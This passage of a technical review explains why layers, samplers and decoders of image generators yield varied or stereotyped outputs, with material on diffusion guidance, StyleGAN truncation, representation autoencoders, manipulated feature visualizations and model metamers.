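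The noise had almost no effect in the best version, where its standard deviation was 10⁻¹⁷. Larger amounts mostly made the images worse without reliably speeding up the chain. A proper sampler of this type needs noise with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4, when it gives the class gradient a weight of 1, as this one does. The chain produces more varied images, but nothing guarantees that they appear with the right frequencies.

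The improvement was also incomplete. Nguyen and colleagues measured the structural similarity of image pairs from the same class, where a lower value means more variety. It averaged 0.10 for real photographs and 0.23 for generated images. Of the 1,000 generated classes, 829 met the lenient standard of being more varied than the least varied class of real photographs.

The decoder itself may have removed some of the variety. Adding random noise to a photograph's features, up to 20% of their average value, hardly changed the decoded image. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may push outputs towards the most common kinds of image, so that many states give nearly the same picture. A decoder like this one can lose differences between states as well as the differences within a state that an averaging decoder loses.

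### The inverse set of a unit

Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán (2020), in *Sampling the "Inverse Set" of a Neuron*, dropped maximization altogether. They define a unit's inverse set as all natural-looking images x that excite it to a level between two chosen values:

z₁ ≤ f(x) ≤ z₂

To explore the set, they look for images within this range that are as far apart as possible. They measure the distance between images in AlexNet's FC6 features because raw pixel distance is too sensitive to small changes. They first find ten images that meet the condition, then take small steps that stay within the range and move away from the earlier images, until they have 500 images.

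In one experiment, ten searches for a volcano started from the same random point, with the same decoder and the same range of activity. The ten images were almost identical without the distance term and clearly different with it. Only the search procedure had changed, not the classifier or decoder, so the near copies revealed little about what the unit responds to.

The images also depend on the range of activity sampled. A unit in CONV5 that other researchers had identified as a face detector gave mostly human faces at activities between 170 and 200, but furry dog faces between 260 and 300. Maximizing its activity would favor the dogs and miss the human faces.

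For three classes, Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán compared their 500 images with 500 from *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, using the same decoder. The average distance between their images was 16% larger for volcanoes, 20% larger for cardoons and 22% larger for toilet paper. However, their method maximizes this distance, and they give no figure for real photographs. The method also seeks out extremes, so it can show how wide the set of images is but not how common each kind is.

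### Adding the missing details on the way down

A decoder can also make its own random choices at each layer. *A Backward Pass Through a CNN Using a Generative Model* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes a decoder of this kind for VGG, a deeper classifier than AlexNet. It starts with only a class label and works down to the pixels. At every layer, it picks one of several sets of filters at random, and at some layers it also shifts the result slightly.

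Researchers trained a generative model on 3,000 computer-drawn images of airplanes, and its samples showed many different planes. Then, for each group of five samples, they fixed the random choices at the second-to-top layer and sampled only the layers below. The planes within each group looked much more alike, so most of the variation came from the second-to-top layer. To fit the data, the model needed 500 sets of filters at that layer but only five at each of the others.

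Wang and colleagues conclude that the classifier keeps most of the information about an individual plane until very late. This agrees with the reconstructions from AlexNet, and with Harun and colleagues' finding that most widely used ImageNet classifiers have no "tunnel" of compressing layers. But Wang and colleagues had removed VGG's fully connected layers, so their second-to-top layer was VGG's last pooling layer. They also judged the variation by eye and used a single class.

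The label "airplane" is the same for every plane, so all the differences between the samples come from choices that the decoder makes afterwards.

### Decoders that draw from the pre-image

Diffusion models make such choices in many small steps, even though training still uses squared error. The network receives a noisy image and the state s, and its best output is the average of all clean images compatible with both. When the noise is high, this average covers nearly the whole pre-image of s. As the noise decreases, fewer images remain compatible, and the average approaches a single sharp image.

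In the two-stroke example, adding noise with a standard deviation of 10 to every pixel of an image with the stroke on the left makes the stroke almost invisible. The typical odds in favor of the left are then only e^0.2 to 1, so the best estimate is a 55% gray stroke on the left and a 45% gray one on the right. At a standard deviation of 2, the typical odds are e^5 to 1, and the best estimate is a nearly black stroke on the left with less than 1% gray on the right. Generation starts from pure noise, which happens to favor one side slightly, and the later steps settle on one of the two positions. With different noise, the same state can give the other stroke.

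Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) used this kind of decoder in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*. They froze encoders trained on unlabeled images, then trained a diffusion model to generate images from the encoders' representations. This let them generate many images from one state and compare them. Features that all the samples share may be encoded in the state, while the state probably doesn't specify the features that vary.

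Such encoders usually have a few extra layers on top, called the projector, which people use during training and then remove. Samples from the layer below the projector stayed close to the original photograph, even in respects that training was supposed to make irrelevant. Samples from the projector's output, which is deeper, shared the photograph's general subject but varied much more in other ways. Many different images can produce the same coarse state. A decoder that samples from those images gives varied outputs, while one that averages them gives a blurry image.

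A diffusion decoder trained on the 32 states of layer 10 in the 2017 network could likewise produce digits as varied as real handwriting, but the layer would still distinguish digits as poorly as before.

Ramesh and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to CLIP in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, the paper behind the image generator DALL·E 2. CLIP encodes images and captions as lists of numbers, so that an image and its caption get similar lists. Decoding one image's list several times gave variations that kept the subject and style but changed smaller details. The researchers could also control how much changed. When they added no randomness and calculated the starting noise from the original image, the decoder reproduced that image closely, because the starting noise contained the details that the CLIP list lacked.

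Some of the variations show gaps in what CLIP encodes. When the original showed a red cube on top of a blue one, the decoder often mixed up the cubes' colors. The list of numbers apparently recorded the objects and the colors, but not reliably which color belonged to which object.

A detail that appears in every sample can also come from the decoder. When Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a decoder on features calculated from black-and-white versions of photographs, it often colored skies blue and grass green, although the features contained no color information. A blue sky in every sample from one state is therefore weak evidence that the state encodes blue. It would be more informative to compare states from the same scene with different sky colors. If an orange sunset also comes out blue, the color is the decoder's default, but if it comes out orange, the state must contain some information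 about the color.

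## Where current image generators keep or lose variety

The network that produced stereotyped digits was small, with only five units in its last layer. Current image generators learn from large collections of photographs and have hundreds of millions of weights. When their outputs look alike, the usual cause is a sampling setting that people choose because it makes each image look better.

Researchers often measure the variety of these outputs by recall. They convert real and generated images into lists of features with a pretrained network, then draw a ball around each generated image, just large enough to reach its few nearest generated neighbors. Recall is the share of real images that lie inside at least one ball. Precision, which measures realism, is the share of generated images that lie inside balls drawn the same way around real images. Even a perfect generator would score below 1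 on both, because a finite sample leaves gaps between the balls.

Recall measures how much of the range of real images a generator covers, but not how often it produces each kind. A generator that produced a prototype nine times out of ten could still score well if its remaining images were varied enough. A third score, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares the mean and covariance of the two sets of features. A lower FID is better, but it combines realism and variety in a single number.

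### Noise and truncation in GANs

A traditional GAN receives all its random numbers at the deep end. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, changed this in a design known as StyleGAN. Its deepest layer is a grid of learned constants, the same for every image, so that layer contributes no variety at all. The variety enters through two other routes:

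- A small network turns 512 random numbers, z, into 512 others, w. These set the "style" of each of the 18 layers by rescaling its features across the whole image.
- Each layer also receives its own noise, with a separate random number for every position in the image.

The layers run from a coarse grid of 4 by 4 positions to a fine one of 1,024 by 1,024. Karras and colleagues copied the styles of some layers from one face to another to find out what each group controls. The coarsest layers, up to 8 by 8, determined pose, face shape and eyeglasses. Layers of 16 by 16 and 32 by 32 changed smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open. The finest layers mainly changed the color scheme and small-scale texture.

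The noise has much less influence. In coarse layers, it produces large curls of hair and background features, while in fine layers it produces finer curls and skin pores. Without noise, faces look smooth and painted. But changing the noise doesn't change identity or pose, so a StyleGAN without noise would lose texture but still generate many different people. Adding the noise improved FID from 4.88 to 4.42 on one set of faces, but only from 5.07 to 5.06 on another.

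StyleGAN can generate an average face from the same layers if the user applies truncation, which pulls every w towards the mean:

w′ = w_mean + ψ(w − w_mean)

At ψ = 1, nothing changes. At ψ = 0.7, which Karras and colleagues used for their sample images, the spread of w falls to 70% and its variance to 49%. At ψ = 0, every sample has the same w, so all the faces converge to one average-looking face and only the noise can still vary. This face is sharp because StyleGAN averages the styles rather than the finished images.

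People use truncation because rare faces seldom appear in the training data and the generator tends to draw them badly. Keeping w near the mean avoids these failures but loses some variety. Users can also truncate only the coarse layers, as Karras and colleagues did for their sample images, which narrows the range of poses and face shapes without affecting fine detail. In this design, the average face comes from the choice of ψ, because the trained network is the same at ψ = 0 and ψ = 1.

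More variety can also make images worse. When Karras and colleagues gave different layers styles from four independent draws, the FID of an ordinarily trained StyleGAN worsened from 4.42 to 17.41. With training on mixed styles, it worsened less, from 4.40 to 9.03. Coarse and fine features are related in real faces, and independent draws don't preserve that relationship.

GANs can also lose variety without truncation, since they may never learn to produce some kinds of image. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for several generators of 512 by 512 photographs. BigGAN-deep scores higher than StyleGAN-XL on realism (precision of 0.88 against 0.77) but lower on variety (recall of 0.29 against 0.52). The two GANs differ in design as well as in sampling, so the comparison can't show how much truncation contributes.

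### What the layers of a GAN determine

Jeon and colleagues measured how much an image can still vary once part of a layer's state is fixed. For one generated image, they recorded whether each unit in a layer had a positive or negative value. They then used an optimization procedure to find the units that mattered most for the image. Finally, they explored the random inputs that left those units' signs unchanged and calculated the standard deviation of the resulting images.

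Their layer numbers rise towards the image, so layer 2 in the table is the deepest in the sense used here:

| Generator | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.298 | 0.279 | 0.145 |
| Churches | 0.312 | 0.256 | 0.175 |

Fixing the signs in a deep layer left about twice as much variation in the faces as fixing them near the image. Deep layers kept the angle or overall shape constant, but the details could still change. If a deep state always led to one stereotyped picture, we would expect fixing the deep signs to leave less variation, not more.

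But a pattern of signs is only part of a deep layer's state. These generators add no noise in later layers, so the complete state would determine exactly one image. The variation came from differences in how strongly the units were active. The standard deviation also depends on how far the search traveled through the random inputs, and each figure is an average over only ten starting images.

Janik (2021), in *Aesthetics and neural network image representations*, randomized the weights of one BigGAN block at a time. Randomizing the first block destroyed all resemblance to the original object. When the second block was randomized, the image often kept a dominant shape, such as the round outline of an espresso, but the shape was made of unrelated materials. BigGAN also feeds the random input and the class label directly into every later block, which may explain how the shape survived. The deepest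 layers therefore strongly affect what an image shows, but they are not its only source of information.

### Sampling only the deepest variables of a hierarchical VAE

A hierarchical VAE draws new random values at every layer, starting with the deepest. To see what the deepest variables contribute, one can sample only those and set every other variable to the mean that the next deeper layer predicts. This removes variety even if the VAE has learned its data perfectly.

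Suppose each layer has one variable with variance 1, and the correlation between neighboring layers is 0.9. Each variable is then 0.9 times the one above it, plus fresh noise of variance 0.19. Sampling every layer gives a variance of 1 next to the image, however many layers there are. If we sample only the deepest variable, each step down multiplies the variance by 0.81 and nothing replaces what is lost:

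| Number of layers | Variance next to the image, all sampled | Only the deepest sampled |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.002 |

In the last column, deeper layers give more stereotyped outputs entirely because random draws were replaced with means. Fixing the deepest variable and sampling the rest would instead give a variance of 0.85 with ten layers. The two parts of the variance add up to 1, as the law of total variance requires.

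Real VAEs are nonlinear and their correlations differ between layers, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism but don't predict how much variety a particular model loses. After posterior collapse, the deepest variables would contribute nothing, and sampling only those variables would give the same image every time.

Setting variables to their means also creates unusual inputs. For 512 independent variables with variance 1, a typical draw lies about 22.6 units from the mean, and almost no draw lies close to it. A decoder trained on typical draws may therefore produce an unusually smooth image when all of the variables are set to their means. A milder version multiplies the standard deviation used for sampling by a "temperature" below 1. A temperature of 0.7 reduces the variance to 49% of its usual value, as truncation with the same factor does for w in StyleGAN.

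### The bottleneck of a diffusion model

Many diffusion models remove noise with a U-Net, a network that shrinks the noisy image through a series of layers to a coarse grid, the bottleneck, and then enlarges it again. The bottleneck is the deepest layer because it is farthest from both the noisy input and the cleaned output. Its features are convenient for editing. For example, adding a suitable vector to them during generation can make a face smile while changing little else.

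Skip connections carry finer features directly from the shrinking half of the network to the enlarging half, so the bottleneck does not have to contain the whole image. The noisy image also passes from one denoising step to the next outside the network. Two images with similar bottleneck features can therefore differ in many details.

A narrow middle layer can still reduce variety if the connections around it are too simple. Cui, Pehlevan and Lu, in *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion*, studied a denoising network with one small hidden layer and one skip connection:

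f(x) = b·x + (1/√d) · W σ(Wᵀx/√d + c)

Here d is the number of values in the image x, W is a table of weights with one column per hidden unit, σ is a nonlinear function, and c depends on the noise level. The paper describes how such a model can lose diversity in a way that resembles mode collapse.

With r hidden units, the second term of the formula can move x in at most r directions. In every other direction, the network can only multiply x by b. Generation starts from noise spread equally in all directions, so the samples stay equally spread across the directions that W doesn't cover. If real images form two separate groups along one of those directions, the samples form a single group, and if real images vary unusually widely along it, the samples vary too little.

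A real U-Net has far richer connections. Newer diffusion models often replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer (DiT), which divides the image into patches and keeps the same number of patches and features in each of its main blocks. A DiT is a useful comparison with the U-Net because it has no bottleneck.

### Classifier-free guidance

Most diffusion models owe their narrowest outputs to guidance. During training, the model sometimes receives a class label or caption and sometimes doesn't, so it learns to predict both with and without the label. During generation, the sampler exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

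ε_guided = ε_label + τ(ε_label − ε_none)

where ε is the noise that the network predicts in the current image, and τ sets the strength. At τ = 0 there is no guidance. In terms of probabilities, the formula corresponds to sampling from

p(x|c) · [p(x|c) / p(x)]^τ ∝ p(x|c) · p(c|x)^τ

where c is the class. An image becomes more likely if it is easy to recognize as a member of its class. Unusual members that resemble other classes become rarer.

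For example, suppose images differ in a single number, which has mean 2 and variance 1 in class c, and mean 0 and variance 4 over all images. With τ = 1, the guided distribution has mean 2.29 and variance 0.57. Guidance has removed 43% of the variance and moved the samples past the class average, away from the other classes. A guided output can therefore look like a caricature of its class rather than an average member. This calculation is only approximate for a diffusion model, because the sampler applies the formula separately at each noise level.

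Zheng and colleagues report scores for ImageNet photographs at 256 by 256 pixels, with and without guidance:

| Model | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADM, a U-Net | 10.94 → 3.94 | 0.69 → 0.83 | 0.63 → 0.53 |
| DiT | 9.62 → 2.27 | 0.67 → 0.83 | 0.67 → 0.57 |
| SiT, a related transformer | 8.61 → 2.06 | 0.68 → 0.82 | 0.67 → 0.59 |
| REPA, a SiT trained to match pretrained features | 5.78 → 1.29 | 0.70 → 0.79 | 0.68 → 0.64 |

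Recall fell by 0.10 both in ADM, which has a bottleneck, and in DiT, which doesn't, so a model can lose variety without a narrow deep layer. (ADM takes its guidance from a separate classifier, which has much the same effect.) These models also receive a class label for each image. The labels fix the balance between classes, so most of the missing variety must be within classes.

FID improved greatly in every row even though recall fell. Someone who chose the guidance strength by FID alone would accept the narrower outputs as an improvement.

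Other kinds of guidance can avoid this loss of variety. AutoGuidance replaces the unlabeled prediction with one from a weaker model that also receives the label, so the sampler moves away from the weaker model's errors. Suppose the real variance is 1, the main model has learned 1.2 and the weaker model has learned 2. With τ = 0.42, the guided variance is 1.03, which is closer to the real variance than either model's. Zheng and colleagues used AutoGuidance of about this strength for their best model, and its recall rose from 0.63 to 0.67.

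### Deep layers and high noise

A diffusion model settles the broad layout of an image in its first, noisiest steps and adds detail in later ones. Deep layers also tend to represent broad features, but noise level and depth can vary independently because every step uses all the layers.

In *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, Favero (2025) analyzed diffusion on artificial data whose large features are made of smaller ones. The theory predicts a phase transition in the generative process, and experiments on images and text confirmed it. Generation can therefore change abruptly at a particular noise level while the network and its layers stay the same.

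The effect of guidance also depends on the noise level. In Zheng and colleagues' models, ordinary classifier-free guidance made FID worse when they applied it from the first step, but gave competitive results when they limited it to a range of noise levels. A plausible reason is that guidance at the start pushes many images towards the same layout, before there is any detail to improve. Newer systems often don't apply guidance at some noise levels, which may be why their recall falls less.

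To test whether a deep layer reduces the variety of outputs, we would have to change that layer while keeping the noise levels and guidance the same. We can't test this by comparing early and late denoising steps.

### Generating a deep representation first

The clearest evidence that deep layers don't always give stereotyped outputs comes from some recent generators that start by sampling the deep features of a pretrained image encoder. In *Return of Unconditional Generation*, Li, Katabi and He (2023) describe a two-stage method called representation-conditioned generation. MoCo v3, an encoder trained without labels, first turns each training image into a list of 256 numbers. A small diffusion model learns to generate new lists from random noise, and a second, much larger generator turns each list into an image.

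The 256 numbers come from the projector on top of the encoder. Bordes and colleagues had found that the projector's output leaves much of an image undetermined, and Li and colleagues saw the same when they generated several images from one list of 256 numbers. The images had the same general subject but differed in appearance, because the second generator adds its own randomness.

Without labels, a standard DiT had an FID of 27.3 on ImageNet, and generating a representation first reduced it to 4.9. The same DiT scored 9.6 with human class labels, so the generated representations improved FID more than the labels did. Generating a representation first also improved another image generator, MAGE-L, from 7.0 to 3.4, and to 2.15 with guidance.

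Li and colleagues also tested the first stage by itself. They calculated the Fréchet distance, the same kind of measure as FID, between generated representations and those of the training images. It was 0.48, compared with 0.38 for a random sample of 50,000 real representations, so the small diffusion model reproduced the mean and covariance of the deep layer almost as well as the real sample did. The top RBM in a deep belief network also has to learn p(s), but nobody has shown that it did so this well in the 2017 experiment.

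Recall was less impressive, at 0.52 for MAGE-L without guidance and 0.53 with it, compared with 0.67 for an unguided DiT with class labels. Li and colleagues didn't report recall for MAGE-L without representations, so it's unclear whether the deep layer or the image generator limited coverage. Still, a recall of 0.52 over a thousand classes indicates far more variety than a handful of prototypes would give.

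They also varied the width of the representation without changing its position in the network, using a smaller version of MAGE:

| Numbers in the representation | FID |
|---|---|
| None | 14.23 |
| 32 | 9.14 |
| 64 | 6.09 |
| 128 | 5.19 |
| 256 | 5.07 |
| 768 | 6.10 |

Narrow representations lost useful information, while the widest one was harder for the first-stage model to learn. This supports the suspicion that the digit network's last layer gave stereotyped outputs more because it was narrow than because it was deep. But FID measures realism as well as variety, and even 32 continuous numbers can hold far more information than five binary units.

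The spread of an encoder's representations also matters. MoCo v3 distributed its representations more evenly than DINO and iBOT, and gave a better (lower) FID of 5.07, compared with 7.53 and 8.05. Li and colleagues suggest that a more even spread preserves more information. An encoder trained with class labels reached 5.51, so even if it compressed its classes, results could still be good when the second generator could supply the missing detail.

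### Diffusion inside a pretrained encoder

Zheng and colleagues went further and ran diffusion directly on the deep features. Their representation autoencoder (RAE) pairs a frozen encoder, usually DINOv2, with a decoder trained to turn the encoder's last-layer features back into images. A diffusion transformer then learns to generate new features of the same kind.

This deep layer has 768 numbers for each of 256 patches, or 196,608, the same number as there are color values in a 256 by 256 image. SD-VAE, the standard autoencoder for earlier diffusion models, keeps only 4,096.

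An ordinary DiT at first learned these features poorly, with an FID of 23.1. Zheng and colleagues found that the transformer had to be at least 768 units wide, the number of features in each patch. They then changed the noise levels used in training to suit the larger number of features, which reduced FID to 4.8. Because generated features never quite match real ones, they also trained the decoder on slightly noisy features, which reduced FID to 4.3.

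With a wider output stage and longer training, FID fell to 1.51 without guidance. Precision and recall changed in opposite directions along the way:

| Training epochs | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.71 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 80 | 2.16 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| 800 | 1.51 | 0.79 | 0.63 |

The encoder was frozen, so the deep layer's encoding of each real image stayed the same throughout training. The generator covered more of the variety in those encodings as training continued. A recall score from early in training would have made the layer look more restrictive than it was.

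*Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026), however, reports that adding a semantic summary of the image to a SiT raised precision from 0.70 to 0.81 but lowered recall from 0.65 to 0.56 after 80 epochs. It suggests that the summary commits the model to a clear class early, leaving less room for variation, and notes that the RAE behaves similarly at 80 epochs. The RAE later recovered part of the difference, but its unguided recall of 0.63 is still below the 0.67 of DiT and SiT. Generating from deep features may therefore modestly reduce variety, though AutoGuidance removed this loss in the RAE's case.

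Zheng and colleagues also trained the same kind of transformer directly on pixels, with 768 values per patch to match the deep features. After 80 epochs its FID was 30.6, compared with 2.16 for the transformer trained on the features, so generating from the deep layer worked much better.

### The details that deep features leave out

Encoders like DINOv2 learn to recognize what an image shows, and they can drop details that don't help with this. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) points to color and texture in particular. It compares autoencoders by peak signal-to-noise ratio, where a gain of 10 decibels means a tenth of the squared pixel error. SVG, an earlier system built on pretrained features, scored 21.9 decibels, and SD-VAE scored 25.7. The researchers' own system, which adds a small encoder to supply only the missing details, reached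 32.5.

These figures are consistent with Zheng and colleagues' finding that images reconstructed from DINOv2 features had a better FID than those from SD-VAE. Pixel error measures whether the decoder restored the original details, while FID measures whether the details look realistic overall. The RAE's adversarially trained decoder can add plausible texture, but it always produces the same texture from the same features, so the output lacks any variety that the features omit.

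Adding detail back does not always improve generation. An encoder's shallower layers contain more fine structure, which can be included by averaging several layers instead of using only the last. *Rethinking the Reconstruction–Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work found unguided generation was best from the last layer alone, while guided generation was best with about seven layers. Using all 23 layers gave sharper reconstructions but worse generated images.

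Du and colleagues found that the decoder caused some of the poor quality that many researchers had attributed to detailed features being harder to generate. They trained a new decoder on averages of random subsets of layers, which made it less sensitive to small errors. When it replaced the old decoder on the same 50,000 sets of generated features, the unguided FID fell from 3.01 to 2.21.

With guidance, the new decoder made no difference in the end. Du and colleagues instead kept the old decoder and ran the diffusion process just after its first linear step, where differences that affect the pixels more are larger. This reduced the guided FID from 1.25 to 1.07 with all 23 layers and gave 0.984 with seven. They did not report recall, so these gains may reflect fewer visible errors more than greater variety.

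## What stereotyped samples show about a representation, and what they do not

When a deep layer generates prototypes, it is tempting to conclude that the layer stores prototypes. That conclusion depends on four claims:

1. The outputs vary less than real examples of the same class.
2. The sampler draws hidden states about as often as real data produce them.
3. The decoder turns different states into different images.
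4. Each of the few states that the layer uses stands for a typical example.

Comparing samples with real data can establish the first claim, but the others need separate evidence. The fourth can be false even when the first three are true. In layer 10 of Song and colleagues' network, for example, the state 01101 resembles an upright 7 no more than a slanted one, and the decoder determines which image appears. A layer with few states therefore can't distinguish certain images, but it hasn't necessarily stored a typical one.

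Three imaginary digit networks show why drawing more samples doesn't help explain stereotyped outputs. Network A has ten hidden states, one per digit. Network B has a separate state for each of its 60,000 training images, but its sampler reaches only ten of them, one per digit. Network C also has 60,000 states and its sampler reaches them all, but its decoder draws only one image per digit. All three generate the same ten images, equally often. Encoding the training images identifies A, because it gives them only ten distinct states (3.3 bits) instead of 60,000 (15.9 bits). Decoding those states then distinguishes B, which produces varied digits, from C, which still produces the same ten images.

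### Tests that tell the causes apart

| Test | Points to the states | Points to the sampler | Points to the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the distinct states that real images of one class produce | There are few states | There are many states, but generated samples use few of them | There are many states, and generated samples use them too |
| Encode held-out images (ones not used in training) and decode their states | The outputs are alike, and so are the states | The outputs vary as much as the originals | The outputs are alike although the states differ |
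| Replace an averaging decoder with a sampling one | Images from a single state vary as much as the whole class | Images from real states vary, but images from generated states stay alike | Each real state now gives a close match to its own image |
| Start sampling chains from many encoded images | The outputs are alike before the first update, and so are the states | The outputs start out varied and become alike | The outputs are alike from the start although the states differ |
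| Compare layers of equal width at different depths | The deeper layer uses fewer states | Both layers use as many states for real data, but the sampler reaches fewer in the deeper one | The sampler reaches as many states in both, but the deeper layer's images vary less |

Counting distinct states is simplest when the units are binary. If the units take continuous values, nearly every image has its own state, so the researcher has to decide how close two states must be to count as one. The count also can't exceed the number of images, so 6,000 examples of a 3 can give at most 6,000 states, or 12.6 bits.

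The resolution of a whole layer reflects both differences between digits and differences within each digit. In a layer with 10 bits of resolution, 3.3 bits might identify the digit. The other 6.7 would allow about 100 equally common states per digit, so if every generated 3 looked the same, the layer would be an unlikely cause.

Held-out images matter because a decoder may have memorized the training images, and because some classifiers collapse their training images without collapsing new ones. A sampling decoder can invent plausible details, so one has to compare its outputs with the original image as well as measure how much they vary. To compare depths, one should train a new decoder of the same size for each layer. Otherwise the deeper layer's images pass through more steps on the way to the pixels.

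Several causes can act at once, so it helps to measure how much variety disappears at each stage. Suppose the slant of real 3s has a variance of 100. If decoding their hidden states gives images with a variance of 60, and newly generated 3s have a variance of 15, then encoding and decoding removed 40 and the sampler removed another 45.

Song and colleagues counted states, but only for all digits together. Their results show that layer 10 merges many images. They did not run the other tests, so nobody knows how much variety the sampler and the decoder removed.

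### Near-identical pictures from an unchanged layer

In feature visualization, researchers search for an image that activates a single unit as strongly as possible and use it to explain what the unit responds to. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) made all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 classifier give nearly the same image without changing the network's accuracy on real photographs.

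One way to manipulate visualizations relies on their exciting units much more strongly than photographs do. It adds a term to the output of each unit in a layer. The term is zero for photographs and takes effect only at higher levels of activity, where it steers the search towards a chosen picture. Anyone who judged the layer by the resulting pictures would conclude that it detects only one thing, although its units still differ from one another as much as before in how they respond to photographs.

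A second method, the "fooling circuit", swaps the pictures of different units. Take a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to donuts. An added classifier E outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a visualization. A new unit A then combines them, in effect as

A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

where k is a large number. If D is 3, F is 8 and k is 100, A is 8 for a photograph and 3 for a visualization. It therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a donut. Geirhos and colleagues did this for the whole last layer of a network called Inception-V1. E was right 99.49% of the time, and the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

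Both tricks require someone to alter the network. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether visualizations can also mislead in an unaltered network, Inception-V1. They visualized its class units, fed the pictures back in, and compared the activity in each layer with the activity produced by photographs of the same class. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. In the first two thirds of the layers, the visualizations scored close to 0. For example, photographs of cats were about as similar in those layers to visualizations of the "cat" unit as to photographs of pizza.

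The similarity rose in the last third of the layers, but this doesn't show that the earlier layers processed the visualizations in the same way as photographs. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualization needn't share low-level features, such as fine textures, with photographs, but the mismatch extended to layers that other researchers had described as responding to parts of objects.

They also proved that an image that maximizes a unit's activity, even together with one that minimizes it, guarantees almost nothing about other images. Consider a unit with two inputs between 0 and 1 and the activity

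f(x₁, x₂) = w·x₁ + (1 − w)·x₂

where w is an unknown number between 0 and 1. The maximum is always 1, at (1, 1), and the minimum is always 0, at (0, 0). But the activity for the input (1, 0) is w, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Guessing 0.5 limits the error to 0.5, and no other rule guarantees a smaller one. Geirhos and colleagues prove similar results for neural networks in general.

These are worst-case results, so they don't show how often visualizations mislead in practice. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and always alongside real images. They also conclude that an outside auditor, such as a regulator, can't rely on visualizations of a network that someone else trained.

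Newer methods are designed to produce more natural pictures. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the statistics of features from real images and traces which parts of the network matter for the chosen unit, with the stated goal of generating prototypical images. The results may be easier to understand, but their prototypical look comes partly from the method, so it is poor evidence that the unit itself represents a prototype.

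### Images that match a deep layer but look like noise

Visualizations maximize the activity of one unit. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) instead matched the activity of a whole layer. They started from random noise and adjusted it until the layer responded almost exactly as it did to a chosen photograph. They call the result a model metamer, after the term for physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart.

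A metamer was accepted only if it passed two checks. At the matched layer, the network's responses to the metamer and the photograph had to be far more similar, by three different measures, than its responses to randomly paired training images. The network also had to put the metamer and the photograph in the same class. If no connections bypass the matched layer, the responses in every later layer match too.

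People sorted metamers from ten image networks into 16 categories. They did well with metamers from early layers, but their accuracy was close to chance (6.25%) for the last layers. Many of these last-layer images looked like noise, and people's errors showed no reliable pattern. The networks still classified the metamers as well as they classified the photographs. Results were similar for two speech networks, where people identified a spoken word from 793 options.

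The correlations between the two patterns of activity were generally close to 1, so poor matching doesn't explain the results. Networks trained without labels failed in the same way. Some changes to training and design made the metamers easier to recognize, but never as easy as natural images. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), which applies the method to networks that process graphs, notes that the most helpful change in the original study was adversarial training, which means training on images altered slightly to mislead the network.

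A deep state that produces a clean prototype can therefore also match an image that looks like noise. The layer responds to both the same way, so the natural appearance of generated images must come from the decoder. This extends what Mahendran and Vedaldi found when they weakened the penalty on unnatural images.

A layer can have noise-like metamers (different images that put it in the same state) and still distinguish between real images. Suppose images have 784 pixels, each black or white, and a layer has 500 binary units. There are 2^784 possible images and at most 2^500 states, so each state covers at least 2^284 images on average, nearly all of which look like noise. The layer could still give each of 60,000 real digits its own state. Metamers can come from anywhere among the possible images, but the variety of generated digits depends on how the layer treats the tiny fraction that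 look like handwriting.

Much of the mismatch with human vision seems to be specific to each network. Feather and colleagues found that people recognized a network's metamers best when other networks did too. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that late-layer metamers of single networks are unrecognizable, but reports that images matched to several networks at once can look natural. Matching several networks rules out images that only one of them confuses with the original.

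### Sampling the inputs that share an activation

Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, developed a method that samples only valid inputs, in their case text and sums, from those that a network represents in nearly the same way. If z is the activity produced by one input at some point in the network, they look for all inputs x that satisfy

D(f(x), z) ≤ ε

where f(x) is the activity that x produces, D is a measure of distance and ε is a chosen threshold. Whatever these inputs have in common is the information that the activity contains.

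To find inputs whose representations are close to a given representation z, Huang and colleagues trained a small language model as a decoder, which receives z and generates text. The decoder learned to recover the exact original input, so its ordinary samples were too similar to each other to cover the whole set of such inputs. The researchers therefore raised the probability of less likely characters and added noise to z. They then ran every sample through the original network and measured how far its representation was from z, so that they would not count a bad guess by the decoder as a match.

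The remaining danger is that the decoder never generates some kinds of matching input, which would make the activity seem to contain more information than it does. For example, if many sentences about John gave the same activity but the decoder produced only those in which John is on leave, a reader would wrongly conclude that the activity records that he is on leave. Too little variety in samples from one state therefore makes the state look more specific than it is, whereas too little variety in samples from a whole layer makes the layer seem to distinguish less than it does.

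Huang and colleagues checked for missing inputs by listing every possible input in one case study and by constructing counterexamples elsewhere. One network had to count how often a given letter occurred in a string. At one point in its first layer, strings with three g's gave nearly the same activity as some with four. After the next processing step, only strings with three g's gave activity similar enough to count as a match. In the second layer, strings with three c's or three m's also matched, so the network had kept the count and largely dropped the letter, which was no longer needed to give the answer.

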